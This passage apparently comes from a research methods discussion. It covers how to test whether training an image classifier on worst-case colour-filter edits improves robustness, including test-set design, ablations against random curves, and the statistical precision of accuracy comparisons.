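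The test photographs should include pictures edited with the filters left out of training, pictures retouched by hand, and phone and camera shots of the same objects. For each edited picture, the researchers could find the AdvCF curves that best reproduce the edit from the original and measure the remaining difference. They could then rank real edits by how far they lie outside the filter space, which they cannot do from the formula alone when a filter is complicated.

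If worst-case training helps only where the remaining difference is small, its benefit comes from covering those particular edits. If it also helps with sepia and dark corners, the classifier has probably become less dependent on color or tone more generally. If training with random curves works just as well, the search isn't worth doing.

A comparison has to report each version's accuracy on both unedited and edited photographs, so that readers can work out which version would make fewer errors on their own mix of pictures. With 50 test photographs for each of the hundred classes, an accuracy near 75 percent has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Detecting differences of a point or less would therefore require more photographs and several training runs of each version.
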